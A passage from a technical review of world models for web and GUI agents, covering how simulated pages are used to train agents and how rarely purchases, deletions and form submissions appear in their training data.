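Xu and colleagues then gave the predictions to agents and found that no format was best everywhere. Code worked well on screens similar to the training data and guided capable agents effectively. Text was more reliable on unfamiliar apps and when agents carried out whole tasks in a running phone environment. Dialogs for closing an account or disputing a payment are likely to be rare in training data, so I expect text to be safer for them, although the comparison didn't test such dialogs separately.

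A filter in the data preparation may matter here too. Following Code2World, Xu and colleagues showed a model the screens before and after each action and asked it for five actions that could explain the difference. They kept the example only if the real action was among the five. This removes mislabeled recordings, but probably also some correct ones in which an action had a surprising result, such as a tap on "Pay" that returned the user to the home page.

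### No predicted screen

In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent doesn't need an image of the resulting screen to choose an action. If pressing "Send" leads to a login page, the agent needs to know that it must log in, but not what the page looks like. They mention payments and account deletion as cases where predicting the outcome helps.

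Yu and colleagues also found that models generating screenshots or HTML often produced something close to the current screen even when the real next screen was very different. This happened more often the bigger the real change was. They call this the *identity shortcut*. If it occurs after a click on "Place order", the prediction shows the checkout page again, and an agent that uses the prediction to look ahead may conclude that the button is harmless.

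Their own model receives the task, the screenshot, the history and several candidate actions from an existing agent. It turns all this into one internal list of numbers, which two small components use during training:

- The *action head* scores the candidates and learns to prefer the action in the recording.
- The *transition head* predicts a compressed representation of the next screen. Training moves this prediction closer to the representation of the real next screen and further from those of the current screen and of unrelated transitions.

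Pushing the prediction away from the current screen counteracts the identity shortcut. The unrelated transitions help the model distinguish outcomes that look alike. In one example, choosing "Most popular" or "Closest" in a filter menu gives screens that differ only in which option is active. A document's sharing setting presents the same difficulty.

After training, Yu and colleagues remove the transition head and keep only the candidate scores. They report relative gains in success rate of up to 31.9% on recorded tasks and 40.6% on live ones, compared with models that generate screens, and up to 98.9% less delay.

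For consequential actions, this design has two drawbacks. The transition head is trained only on the action taken in each recording, so its training data doesn't show what would have followed from a wrong choice, such as clicking "Delete account" instead of "Log out". The finished system also doesn't generate pages, so a developer can't run a practice session in it, and if it gives "Delete account" a low score, nobody can see what result it predicted.

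## How are predicted pages turned into training data for agents?

When an agent practises on predicted pages, the developer has to decide which of the practice sessions the agent should learn from, and how.

Most groups have used supervised fine-tuning. They keep the sessions that went well and train the policy to reproduce the actions in them, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

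where $q$ is the task and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The predicted pages are only inputs here. The policy learns to click "Place order" on pages that look like a checkout, but it learns nothing directly about what the click does. An unrealistic "Thank you for your order" page does its damage earlier, when somebody (usually another language model) decides on the strength of it that the session went well and belongs in the training set.

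Reinforcement learning also uses sessions that went badly, by making their actions less likely. DynaWeb uses reinforcement learning, while WebEvolver, WebSynthesis and WebWorld use supervised fine-tuning.

Xiao and colleagues also tried their world model for look-ahead. It raised an agent's MiniWob++ score from 64.3 to at most 67.5, and they concluded that world models are more useful as a source of training data.

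### Taking turns with the real web

WebEvolver, a system from 2025, trains the policy and the world model in alternation. The loop runs roughly like this:

1. The agent works on tasks on live websites, and the developers record what happens.
2. They train the world model on the recordings.
3. The agent practises on predicted pages, and the developers train the policy on the resulting trajectories.
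4. The improved agent collects new recordings for the world model, and the loop starts again.

A world model is most accurate on the kinds of pages that the recording agent visited. If an early agent never reached the checkout, the model has no recorded checkouts to learn from. A better agent gets further, and its recordings supply the missing examples. Sutton's Dyna agents also corrected their model with new experience.

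The correction needs real pages. According to Xiao and colleagues, WebEvolver's training set has about 5,000 trajectories, which an agent generated by exploring live websites with queries taken from benchmarks. As with DynaWeb, correcting the model on purchases would require real purchases. If the developers stop the agent just before it clicks "Place order", the world model has to predict the outcome without real examples, however many rounds the loop runs.

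WebEvolver reports a 10% gain over earlier self-improving agents on three sets of real-web tasks, including WebVoyager, without using training data from stronger commercial models. The system also uses its world model to look ahead while the agent works, so the 10% gain is for the whole system, not the training data alone.

### Searching a tree of predicted pages

If an agent attempts each task only once, the training data is only as varied as those attempts. *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gets more variety from each task with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search builds a tree whose root is the starting page. Each branch is an action that leads to the page the world model predicts.

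Each round has three steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the root, follow the most promising branch at every fork until reaching a page that the search has not expanded yet.
2. **Expand.** Ask the policy for at least three different actions on that page. The world model predicts the page after each one, and GPT-4 rates from 1 to 5 how well the session so far serves the task.
3. **Update.** Pass the new ratings back up the tree, so that every action on the way carries an average of the ratings below it.

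"Most promising" has an exact meaning. For an action $C$ on a page $P$, the search computes

$$U_C = v_C + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_P}{n_C}}$$

Here $v_C$ is the action's average rating, $n_C$ is how many times the search has tried it, and $n_P$ is how many times the search has visited the page. The constant $c$ sets how much weight rarely tried actions get.

Take the invented checkout again, with a total of 94.90, and suppose the task is to buy the shoes with a discount code. The box for the code is on the basket page, so the agent should go back before it orders. With $c = 1$ and six visits to the checkout so far, the numbers might be:

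| Action on the checkout page | Average rating | Times tried | $U_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place order | 3.0 | 4 | 3.0 + 0.67 = 3.67 |
| Back to basket | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 + 1.34 = 3.84 |
| Use another card | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 + 1.34 = 3.34 |

"Place order" has the best rating because the agent did buy the shoes, though at full price. But the search picks "Back to basket", which it has tried only once. Suppose it then tries entering the code four times with an average rating of 4.5, removing the shoes once with a rating of 1, and "Continue shopping" once with a rating of 2. The rating of "Back to basket" becomes (18 + 1 + 2) / 6 = 3.5, and the search now favors it because of that average.

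This kind of search depends on being able to return to an earlier page. After placing an order and reading the confirmation, the search went back to a checkout where the shoes were still for sale and the card had not been charged. It could do this because the checkout in a tree of predicted pages is stored text, which can be reloaded. On a live shop, the order would stand and the basket would be empty. *Agent Q* (2024) describes a tree search over web pages that executes each selected action in a browser. On a real checkout, such a search would buy the shoes on some branches. A resettable sandbox avoids the purchase, but it must be reset whenever the search leaves a branch that changed something.

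*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, the paper that introduced WebDreamer, describes backtracking as central to tree search. In the 2026 conference version of *WebSynthesis*, Gao, Ye and colleagues give irreversible changes on real sites as a main reason for searching in a simulation.

WebSynthesis stores each predicted page under its URL and reuses it when another branch of the simulated search tree reaches the same URL. This saves computation and keeps the model from generating two versions of one page, but it can also give the agent an outdated page. A basket usually has the same URL before and after an order. If the search stored the basket page with shoes in it, an agent that places the order and reopens the basket would still see the shoes. Likewise, an address the agent has deleted would still appear in a stored address book page. Gao and colleagues describe no exception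 for actions that change the server's data.

### From the tree to the training set

Gao and colleagues first use GPT-4 to find near-duplicate actions in a finished tree, such as two searches for the same bus stop in slightly different words, and merge them. They then extract two kinds of trajectory. A "valuable" trajectory is a path from the root to a page whose rating exceeds a threshold. A "rollback" trajectory includes a mistake: the agent takes a branch that failed, GPT-4 writes a short reflection on why it was wrong, and the agent issues the action "go_back" and takes the branch that worked.

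Both kinds help. The table below gives success rates on WebArena tasks for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, after training on different parts of the data. (The warm-up consists of about 15,000 exercises in describing pages, explaining what buttons do and predicting how a page will change.)

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rollback trajectories only | 1.49% |
| Valuable trajectories only | 5.97% |
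| Both | 9.70% |
| Both, after the warm-up | 14.93% |

Agents trained only on rollbacks became too cautious and went back too early. They hesitated everywhere, not just on pages where caution might be useful, such as payment pages.

Rollback trajectories are risky for consequential actions. In the example, "Place order" is a failed branch and "Back to basket" the successful one, so in the extracted trajectory the agent could place the order, notice that the discount is missing, go back, enter the code and place the order again. On a real site, an agent that had learned this would order the shoes twice. The extraction does not distinguish a wrong click that opened a page from one that spent money. A developer could probably fix this fairly easily by discarding rollbacks that go back past a purchase, a deletion or a sent message, but would first need a way to recognize such actions.

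### Does synthetic data beat real data?

Gao and colleagues claim in the conference version that on WebArena, WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Online (another set of tasks on real websites), agents trained only on synthesized trajectories outperform agents trained on real-world data. In the 2025 preprint's detailed comparison on WebArena, the result depends on the warm-up.

WebSynthesis was compared with OS-Genesis, in which an agent first explores an interface freely and a model then writes tasks that fit what the agent did. OS-Genesis used 7,400 real trajectories from WebArena, while WebSynthesis used about 4,000 synthetic ones. The comparison also included AgentTrek, which builds its trajectories from published web tutorials. All three methods train the same base model.

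| Training data | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis, 7,400 real trajectories | 11.19% | 14.93% |
| WebSynthesis, about 4,000 synthetic trajectories | 9.70% | 14.93% |
| AgentTrek, 20,000 tutorial-based trajectories | 9.70% | 11.94% |

The preprint's headline result compares WebSynthesis with the warm-up (14.93%) to OS-Genesis without it (11.19%). The two tie when both get the warm-up, and OS-Genesis's real data do slightly better when neither does. The headline gap is also only five tasks (20 solved out of 134 against 15), which could easily be chance. With three attempts at each task, it shrinks to two (27 against 25).

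A more modest reading is that 4,000 synthetic trajectories were about as useful as 7,400 real ones, which would still be a good result for developers who can't collect real ones. But Gao and colleagues still used real data. They trained the world model on recorded interactions with WebArena's sites, drew the warm-up exercises from the same sites, and tested the agents there. Developers whose agents will use unfamiliar shopping sites have less reason to expect the same result. The conference version tests on more websites, so the evidence for its claim may be stronger than the preprint's.

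In DynaWeb, by contrast, Ding and colleagues found that agents trained purely on simulated sessions tended to do worse than agents that had only imitated recorded ones, so they mix real sessions into the training.

### Making tasks vague and then concrete again

In a practice session, the task and the website come from different places. If a developer asks for a flight to London on 15 March and the world model invents a timetable without one, the agent fails through no fault of its own. Xiao and colleagues get round this with a procedure they call Abstract-and-Instantiate:

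1. A language model makes a concrete task vague. "Book a flight to London on March 15th" becomes "Book a flight to somewhere on sometime".
2. An agent pursues the vague goal in WebWorld, choosing from whatever the predicted pages offer.
3. They rewrite the recorded session as a concrete task, which now matches a flight that the simulated site really offered.
4. The agent carries out the concrete task, and they keep the trajectory only if it succeeds.

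The procedure produced 8,000 trajectories. Its third step resembles OS-Genesis, except that the exploration happens on predicted pages.

The same procedure is less suited to teaching an agent when not to buy. Suppose the original task is to buy walking shoes for less than 100. The vague version is "Buy some shoes", the agent orders boots for 180, and the rewritten task reads "Buy the leather boots for 180". A purchase that would have broken the customer's limit now matches the request. The agent still gets useful practice in operating a checkout. But since each concrete task describes something an agent has already done, the training set will contain few tasks, if any, where the right response is to leave without buying. Some of the 8,000 successes might also have failed on a real site, since Xiao and colleagues list overly optimistic outcomes among WebWorld's limitations.

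Xiao and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on these trajectories. The table shows success rates in percent before and after.

| Tasks | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob++ | 49.4 | 59.3 | 54.9 | 63.2 |
| WebArena, all | 9.8 | 20.7 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| WebArena, online shop tasks | 17.1 | 20.7 | 15.4 | 24.0 |
| WebArena, GitLab | 9.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 32.7 |
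| WebArena, Reddit-style forum | 5.0 | 23.3 | 6.3 | 21.0 |
| WebArena, other | 18.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.6 |

The smaller model's overall success rate more than doubled, and the larger one came close to the 26.6% that GPT-4o reached in the same test. Both models improved less on shop tasks, where most of WebArena's purchases would be, than on forum tasks and tasks on GitLab, a site where programmers share and manage code. The smaller model gained only 3.6 points on shop tasks, which could be noise given the number of tasks.

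The evaluation compares the trained models with the same models before training, but not with models trained on a similar number of real trajectories. It therefore shows that the synthetic data help, but not how they compare with real data. Part of the gain may also come from simple things the models would learn from any set of successful sessions, such as how to format an action or to keep going instead of giving up. The 8B model took 15.2 steps per WebArena task before training and 19.3 after, which is consistent with it giving up less often.

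### Learning from the score

DynaWeb doesn't build a fixed set of good trajectories, because the policy changes after every round of practice. The starting agent is NNetNav, an existing web agent built on an open model with 8 billion parameters. One round looks like this:

1. Pick a task and a page from a recorded session.
2. Let the policy make several attempts from there, eight in DynaWeb's settings, with the world model supplying the pages.
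3. Have the judging model score each finished attempt 1 or 0.
4. Replace about half of the simulated attempts with expert sessions recorded on real pages.
5. Update the policy and start again.

The update compares each attempt with its group using an *advantage* $A^i$, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average, usually rescaled. Suppose a group of eight contains four expert sessions that all score 1 and four simulated attempts, one of which scores 1. The average is 5/8, so each success has an advantage of +0.375 and each failure −0.625.

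Ding and colleagues then apply an algorithm called Group Sequence Policy Optimization. It looks at all the text $y^i$ that the policy wrote during attempt $i$, including its reasoning, and measures how much more likely the updated policy is to write it than the old one:

$$\rho^i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^i)}\right)^{1/|y^i|}$$

The exponent, with $|y^i|$ the number of tokens, turns this into an average per token, so that long sessions don't produce extreme values. Training then maximizes

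$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho^i A^i,\ \text{clip}(\rho^i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A^i\big)$$

over the $G$ attempts in the group. "Clip" means that values of $\rho^i$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ count as the nearest end of the range. For a successful attempt, the policy gains nothing by raising its probability beyond that limit in one update. One lucky session therefore can't change the agent very much.

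Each attempt as a whole gets one of only two scores. Suppose one of the three failed attempts never left the product page, another ran out of steps at the basket, and the third ordered two pairs of shoes instead of one. All three have an advantage of −0.625, so training discourages them equally, although a customer would mind the third much more. Giving the accidental purchase a lower score, say −5, would be a small change to the algorithm, but the judging model would then have to tell accidental purchases from harmless failures using predicted pages.

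Ding and colleagues compare DynaWeb with several other agents. The table gives success rates on WebArena in percent.

| Agent | Forum | GitLab | Maps | Content management | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav (starting agent) | 16.4 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 25.9 | 15.8 |
| Look-ahead with a world model | 26.5 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| WebRL | 35.6 | 23.5 | 19.1 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 26.7 |
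| DynaWeb | 43.8 | 28.7 | 17.8 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 31.0 |

WebRL was the best of the other methods. Its agent collected practice sessions in running web environments, a trained model scored them, and the agent learned from the results. DynaWeb did better on average without visiting a website during training. Half of its training data came from expert sessions, but these added little new information because the starting agent had already learned by imitation from the same datasets.

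The simulator's quality matters, since the average was only 20.9% with the untrained language model as simulator. On the live websites of WebVoyager, DynaWeb reached 38.7%, against 32.6% for WebRL. Its success rate rose from 24.5% to 43.8% on Amazon but fell from 14.1% to 11.2% on GitHub.

DynaWeb's 31.0% and the 24.3% of the larger model trained with WebWorld are not directly comparable, because the two groups ran their tests differently. GPT-4o scored 14.3% on WebArena in the tests by Ding and colleagues and 26.6% in those by Xiao and colleagues, a gap larger than most of the gains in either paper.

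DreamGym, also from 2025, trains agents with a world model of 8 billion parameters. According to Xiao and colleagues, it uses about 14,000 recorded trajectories from benchmarks such as WebArena and WebShop, a simulated online shop. It stores and reuses past steps (experience replay) and looks up relevant records before generating text (retrieval). Retrieval could be useful for consequential actions. If the stored records include one order where the bank declined the card, the model can use that record when it writes the page after "Place order", even if such cases were too rare to affect its training much. The model also receives the full session history, whereas the world models in WebEvolver and WebSynthesis receive only the latest page.

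### Safety outcomes

WebWorld, DynaWeb and the 2025 version of WebSynthesis report no safety outcomes, such as how often an agent bought something the user hadn't asked for, deleted the wrong record or submitted a form too early. They also don't report results for consequential actions separately. The papers give purchases and form submissions as reasons for simulating, but they measure the share of tasks completed. The 10% gain reported for WebEvolver is also in general task performance.

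The scores for online shops are the closest substitute, but they combine tasks like looking up a price with tasks like placing an order. The scoring also hides accidents. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, a task counts as solved if the agent's final answer or the final web address matches the correct one, so an agent that orders a pair of shoes by mistake still passes if it then reports the right price.

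GPT-4's instructions for rating sessions in the tree search also omit whether an action cost money or went beyond what the user wanted. They cover whether the steps follow logically, whether any are redundant, whether the agent completed the task and whether it handled errors properly. A duplicate order might lose points for redundancy, just as a duplicate search would.

An agent's success rate and its number of accidents could rise together. Suppose a hypothetical agent attempts 100 shopping tasks. Before training, it completes 16, gives up early on most of the others and orders the wrong item twice. After training, it completes 31, but it also reaches the checkout in many of the tasks it fails and orders the wrong item ten times. The published figures would show only that the success rate nearly doubled. The 8B model trained on WebWorld's data had longer sessions, which makes this a realistic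 worry, since an agent that keeps going has more opportunities to click something harmful.

Xiao and colleagues recommend extra domain-specific safety checks before deploying agents trained on WebWorld in high-stakes settings. Some of the missing measurements would be easy to make. In WebArena, for example, researchers could compare the shop's order records before and after each task and count the orders that were not part of the task.

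## Do the training data contain purchases, deletions and form submissions?

A world model can learn what follows a click on "Place order" from recordings of someone placing an order, or from text about online shopping that its underlying language model was trained on. Developers report how many sessions, websites and tokens they collected, but not what the recorded actions did. Judging by their collection methods, data from live websites probably contain almost no completed purchases and a small number of submitted forms, and most recorded deletions probably come from self-hosted copies of sites.

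### From web addresses to recorded sessions

To build WebWorld's very large training set, Xiao and colleagues started their crawl mostly from addresses in FineWeb and CCI 3.0, two collections of web text used to pretrain language models. These supplied about 618,000 English and 64,000 Chinese addresses, and the team added lists of popular sites, including shops. An address usually enters such a collection because a crawler without an account could open the page and found text on it. Such a crawler can reach a shop's product pages but not its checkout or order history, which the shop shows only to a particular customer. So a crawl normally starts several steps away from any purchase.

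Only 15.7% of the addresses still worked, and 85.2% of those passed a check for banned words on subjects such as pornography, gambling and violence. If the 682,000 addresses are the count before filtering, about 91,000 were left. A language model then scored each site on accessibility, suitability, interactivity and engineering quality, and the team dropped those with low scores. The paper gives the share kept at this step as the top 32% in a figure caption but as 85.2% in an appendix. Scoring for interactivity probably makes purchases, deletions and form submissions more common in the data, since it favors pages with buttons and forms over plain articles.

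In the first stage of collection, crawlers took 3 to 10 random actions per site, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. If a purchase takes six correct choices in a row and a crawler has a one in ten chance of making each, the chance of a purchase is one in a million. At that rate, 293,511 crawls would produce about 0.3 purchases, even if every card number were valid. One in ten is a high estimate for a page with dozens of links. By the same calculation, crawlers would attempt a newsletter sign-up, which takes two correct choices, about 2,900 times.

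In the second stage, language-model agents explored sites for up to 30 steps with goals of their own. Xiao and colleagues wrote four prompts for these agents, two of which forbid payments and privacy-sensitive operations. A third, for agents exploring out of curiosity, also forbids submitting forms, posting, deleting, registering and logging in. The fourth has no such ban. It asks for sequences in which later pages depend on earlier actions, and rates filling in a three-step form far above clicking three news headlines. But its shopping example ends at "add to cart", so these sessions probably include many more shopping baskets than order confirmations.

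In the third stage, agents carried out written tasks such as booking a flight, and the team kept only the successful runs. A live airline site requires a passenger's name and a card before issuing a ticket, so a booking counted as successful there may have ended at a list of flights. In a sandbox, an agent could have completed the purchase. It is unclear which the agents used, because the paper describes them working on the corresponding websites, but its table of data sources marks these sessions as not coming from real-world sites.

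Xiao and colleagues give the shares of the three stages as 43.3%, 20.4% and 16.1% of the data. Their own table of sources shows that these are shares of file size, not of sessions:

| Source | Sessions or examples | Share by number | Share by file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crawls | 293,511 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Exploring agents | 38,356 | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Successful task runs | 94,001 | 8.9% | 16.1% |
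| Other groups' agent sessions | 37,568 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Sessions converted to other page formats | 47,855 | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Chat, question answering, written descriptions | 547,758 | 51.7% | 11.0% |

Applying 16.1% to the total of 1.06 million would give about 170,000 task runs, nearly twice the real number. File size is a fair measure of how much each source influences training, because the loss adds up over tokens, but a count of purchases has to start from sessions. Without the chat examples and the converted copies, about 463,000 sessions remain, and 63% of them are random crawls, the source least likely to reach a checkout.

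The team also reports that 77.3% of actions are clicks and 5.1% fill in a field. A click that submits an order is counted the same as one that opens a menu, so we can't tell from these figures how many clicks are purchases. The figures do suggest an upper limit on submissions of longer forms. If every filled field belonged to a five-field form that the agent then submitted, those submissions would make up about 1% of actions. Many of the fields are surely search boxes, so the real share is lower.

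### Two gaps that the filters probably create

The following gaps are inferences from the filtering rules, not measurements.

WebWorld filters out steps with no visible change, which would include actions that change only a record on the server. For example, if a "Save" button stores a new delivery address but leaves the page as it was, the accessibility trees before and after are identical, so the filter removes the step. It could also remove a slow payment. If the bank takes eight seconds to approve the payment and the recorder captures the page after three, the order goes through but the recording shows an unchanged checkout. Most shops eventually show a confirmation, so the filter probably affects saved settings and background deletions more than purchases.

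Keeping only successful runs creates a different gap. A declined card, or a booking form rejected because of an expired passport, usually makes the run fail, and the team then discards it along with the page that explained the refusal. This filter applies only to task runs. Random crawlers that type arbitrary text into forms must often get "Please enter a valid email address", and those pages can stay in the training data. The model can therefore learn that a badly completed form fails, but it has few chances to learn that a correctly completed order can fail too. The missing refusals would push the model towards optimistic bias, the tendency to predict that an action succeeded.

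### How other training sets compare

Dreamer-7B, the world model trained for WebDreamer, learned from more than 3.1 million single interactions. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* describes a program that started from addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and clicked, hovered, typed and selected at random. It favored clicks, as people do, but also performed enough of the other actions. It was more likely to choose elements that had just appeared, such as a button in a newly opened menu, so it might sometimes have reached a "Confirm" button in a dialog. It typed mostly search queries, so it would rarely have completed an address form.

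The developers then removed failed interactions, pages that blocked automation and "potentially harmful data". The last phrase could mean violent content or risky actions, and the main description of the filter doesn't specify. If a rejected form counted as a failure, removing failed interactions could have the same effect as keeping only successes.

DynaWeb's training data are much smaller but more promising. They come from *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 5,577 sessions on 15 live websites and 4,695 on the five self-hosted sites of WebArena. A language model explored each site and, every four steps, was prompted to describe the session so far as a task. If the description didn't fit, the session ended. The resulting tasks include booking flights, buying iPhones, commenting on GitHub issues and posting on Reddit.

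A session labeled "buy an iPhone" on the live Apple site probably stopped at a sign-in or payment page, before any order was placed. A post on WebArena's copy of Reddit, however, creates a real entry in that copy's database. Ding and colleagues trained separate world models for live sites and for WebArena, so the live-site model was probably trained on fewer completed consequential actions, even though mistakes matter more on live sites.

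In the NNetNav data, some actions may also not match the pages that follow them. After labeling a session, Murty and colleagues had a language model write a new action for each page to suit the label, because the original exploration might have been aimless. If a world model trains on these new actions, some examples will pair an action with a page that a different action produced. "Place order" might be followed by a help page, for example. Ding and colleagues removed transitions that looked inconsistent, which should catch the worst mismatches. But their filter could also discard real, unexpected outcomes, such as an order button that returns the customer to the basket because an item has sold out.

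Sandbox data are the most likely source of completed purchases and deletions. Xiao and colleagues say that WebSynthesis, whose world model learned from WebArena, is suited to transitions such as the page load after a form submission. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses 2,839 WebArena trajectories to find 7,730 points where different sessions took different actions from the same page. A checkout where one session ordered and another went back would be an ideal example, because the model would have to learn which result follows each click. The dataset keeps a similar mix of WebArena's sites in its training and test sets, but the mix of consequences may still differ between them.

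*BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) reports a newer collection of 203,238 sessions on the live web, each from a different website. The paper uses them to train agents, but similar recordings could train a world model. The prompt that proposes tasks excludes any that require registration, login or payment, because an agent can't complete them alone and trying would be unsafe. A rule then discards runs that didn't end properly, and a judging model discards those that didn't complete the task. About 30% of the 1.8 million steps remain.

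This filtering helps agents. In a test by Tang and colleagues, an agent trained on the unfiltered sessions completed 24.0% of tasks on live websites, against 33.3% with the full cleaning process. An agent learns to imitate the recorded actions, so mistakes in the data make it perform worse. A world model learns to predict the website's response, which a mistaken click records as accurately as a correct one. Developers who reuse an agent dataset for a world model may therefore be missing useful examples that the filtering removed.

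Tang and colleagues' error analysis suggests that the missing steps matter in practice. In 29 of 100 sessions, their trained agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. A world model trained only on steps that changed the page is unlikely to let an agent practise noticing when a page hasn't changed. If each click had an effect that the page didn't show, such as sending a message, the agent would have repeated it at least four times.

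### Logins, payment details and site rules

The gaps exist partly because data collectors try to respect sites' rules and avoid harming sellers. WebWorld's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Shops commonly list their basket, checkout and account pages there. A site's terms may also prohibit automated orders or accounts in invented names, and buying goods only to return them costs the seller money.

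Many consequential actions, such as deleting a file or changing who can read it, require logging in to an account. Xiao and colleagues did not give their agents invented identities for filling in forms, and they warn that the data may contain personal information. An invented identity would let an agent complete some registration forms, but not purchases that require a valid card.

Some sites block automated visitors. Tang and colleagues tested each address from their own machines before collecting data and dropped the sites that didn't open. In their error analysis, which used a separate set of live websites, 9 of the 100 sessions ended at an "access denied" page, a bot check or a similar barrier. It seems plausible that sites handling money are more likely to have such barriers. If so, filtering for accessible sites removes them disproportionately.

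### An estimate of how rare these actions are

The best evidence on how often web pages offer risky actions comes from people who looked for them. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, had trained annotators label 4,939 actions on 193 websites in 22 domains. Their three classes are:

- SAFE, for actions with trivial effects, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it (1,564 actions, or 32%).
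- LOW, for minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a basket (2,284, or 46%).
- HIGH, for effects that are significant or irreversible, or that may affect other people, such as sending an email, posting a review or deleting an account (1,108, or 22%).

(The class counts add up to 4,956, slightly more than the stated total.) HIGH is close to what this reference calls consequential. But 22% is far too high an estimate for ordinary browsing, because annotators spent up to an hour per site searching for actions that change something. They also filled in forms to reach the final button, which a random crawler rarely reaches.

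The average of 5.7 HIGH actions per site is a better starting point. Suppose the pages that an annotator visited offered 1,000 clickable elements, for example 20 pages with 50 each. About 0.6% of random clicks would then be high-risk. WebWorld's random crawls contain roughly 1.9 million actions, at 6.5 per crawl, so about 11,000 would be high-risk clicks at that rate. If one in ten had the completed form and login it needed, about 1,100 would have taken effect.

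By this estimate, between one in 200 and one in 2,000 actions produces a consequential transition. The figures of 1,000 elements and one in ten are guesses, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Most of these transitions would be contact forms, comments and sign-ups, and purchases would be much rarer.

Xiao and colleagues chose the 1,000 examples in WebWorld's short reasoning stage at random, so even if one in 200 actions were consequential, the examples would include only about five. At one in 2,000, there might be none.

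### Counting what is there

No web or GUI world model seems to have a published count of the destructive transitions in its training set. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, a system that checks a computer-use agent's actions for risk, observe that earlier work on web world models concentrates on task performance. The closest thing to a count comes from *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026), which generates artificial databases and the actions that can change them, with deletion among the possible effects. A sample of 1,500 generated worlds averaged 14.0 actions per world, 2.17 effects per action and 1.38 edits per transition. These are easy to count because a program defines every effect, whereas on a live website only the site's owner can see the server's records.

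A rough count for the web would still be possible. Xiao and colleagues list their training data as openly available, so anyone could search the recorded pages for phrases such as "order number", "has been deleted" or "payment declined". DynaWeb and Dreamer-7B use written descriptions of each change, which would be easier to search.

A classifier could find cases that a phrase search misses. Zheng and colleagues trained small models on their labels, and one that takes accessibility trees as input caught 68.8% of HIGH actions on domains absent from its training data. But high-risk actions are rare, so most flagged transitions could be false positives. Suppose one in 1,000 of a million transitions is high-risk, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 688 real cases and 49,950 false ones, so a person would review about 74 flagged transitions to find each real case.

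The false alarms would also cluster on steps that lead up to a consequential action. Zheng and colleagues found that models often label a "Checkout" button as high-risk when it only opens the next page, and do the same with intermediate steps of a passport application. Unlike a guardrail, an auditor can see the page that followed, because it is in the recording. If that page still asks for a card number, the click wasn't a purchase. The auditor should also check some unflagged transitions to account for the 31% of cases that the classifier misses.

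Audits can also estimate what is missing. *StateCraft* (2026), which concerns video world models, uses a method called Chao1 to estimate that its recorded interface has about 6,362 distinct states. Chao1 adds a correction to the number of kinds already seen:

$$\hat S = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once and $f_2$ the number that appeared exactly twice. If an audit found 40 kinds of refusal page once and 10 kinds twice, the formula would suggest about 80 more kinds that the crawler hadn't recorded. It can't detect pages that the crawler had no chance of reaching, such as those behind a login.

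### Adding what is missing

The evidence is strongest for collecting data in sandboxes, although none of it concerns consequential actions specifically. Dreamer-7B's developers trained it further on 25,000 interactions from VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted sites that includes a shop and a classifieds page. According to *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, the resulting models worked better on those sites than GPT-4o, which had beaten the original Dreamer-7B there. The added interactions amounted to less than 1% of the size of the original dataset.

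A sandbox can also produce the outcomes that the filters remove. Its developer can make the payment step decline certain test cards, put the last pair of shoes in another user's basket, or let a session expire. The developer can also read the database after each action and label the transition with what changed, even if the page doesn't show the change.

What a model learns from a few sites may not carry over fully to others. In experiments by Murty and colleagues, an agent trained only on WebArena's sites completed 28.1% of tasks on live websites, compared with 35.2% for an agent trained on live sites and 4.4% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues compared their data with an equal amount of existing open-source data from far fewer sites. The same model chose the correct next step 41.3% of the time after training on their data and 32.7% after training on the existing data, though data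 cleaning may explain part of the gap. Both results concern agents, but a world model trained on one sandbox's checkout could well have the same trouble with an unfamiliar shop. Training data from several differently built shops would probably be more useful than thousands of orders from one.

Oversampling means showing the rare examples to the model more often than they occur. If consequential transitions make up 0.1% of the data and a developer wants them to make up 5%, each must appear about 53 times as often as each ordinary one. This is easy to do, but the model may memorize individual pages. Repeating some outcomes more than others also changes their relative frequency. If the data contain 97 accepted payments and three declined ones, repeating all of them equally keeps the declined share at 3%. Showing each declined payment ten times and each accepted one once raises that share to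 about 24%, and the model would then predict far too many declined payments.

There is little direct evidence that oversampling works for this purpose. Dreamer-7B's crawler adjusted how often it took each type of action, but a type such as "click" includes clicks on both menus and order buttons. *StateCraft* compares clicking at random positions with choosing among the elements on the screen, using 2,000 simulated 300-step walks per method. Its simulation treats content changes as leaving the state unchanged, so the comparison measures how widely each method explores but not how often it deletes or alters something.

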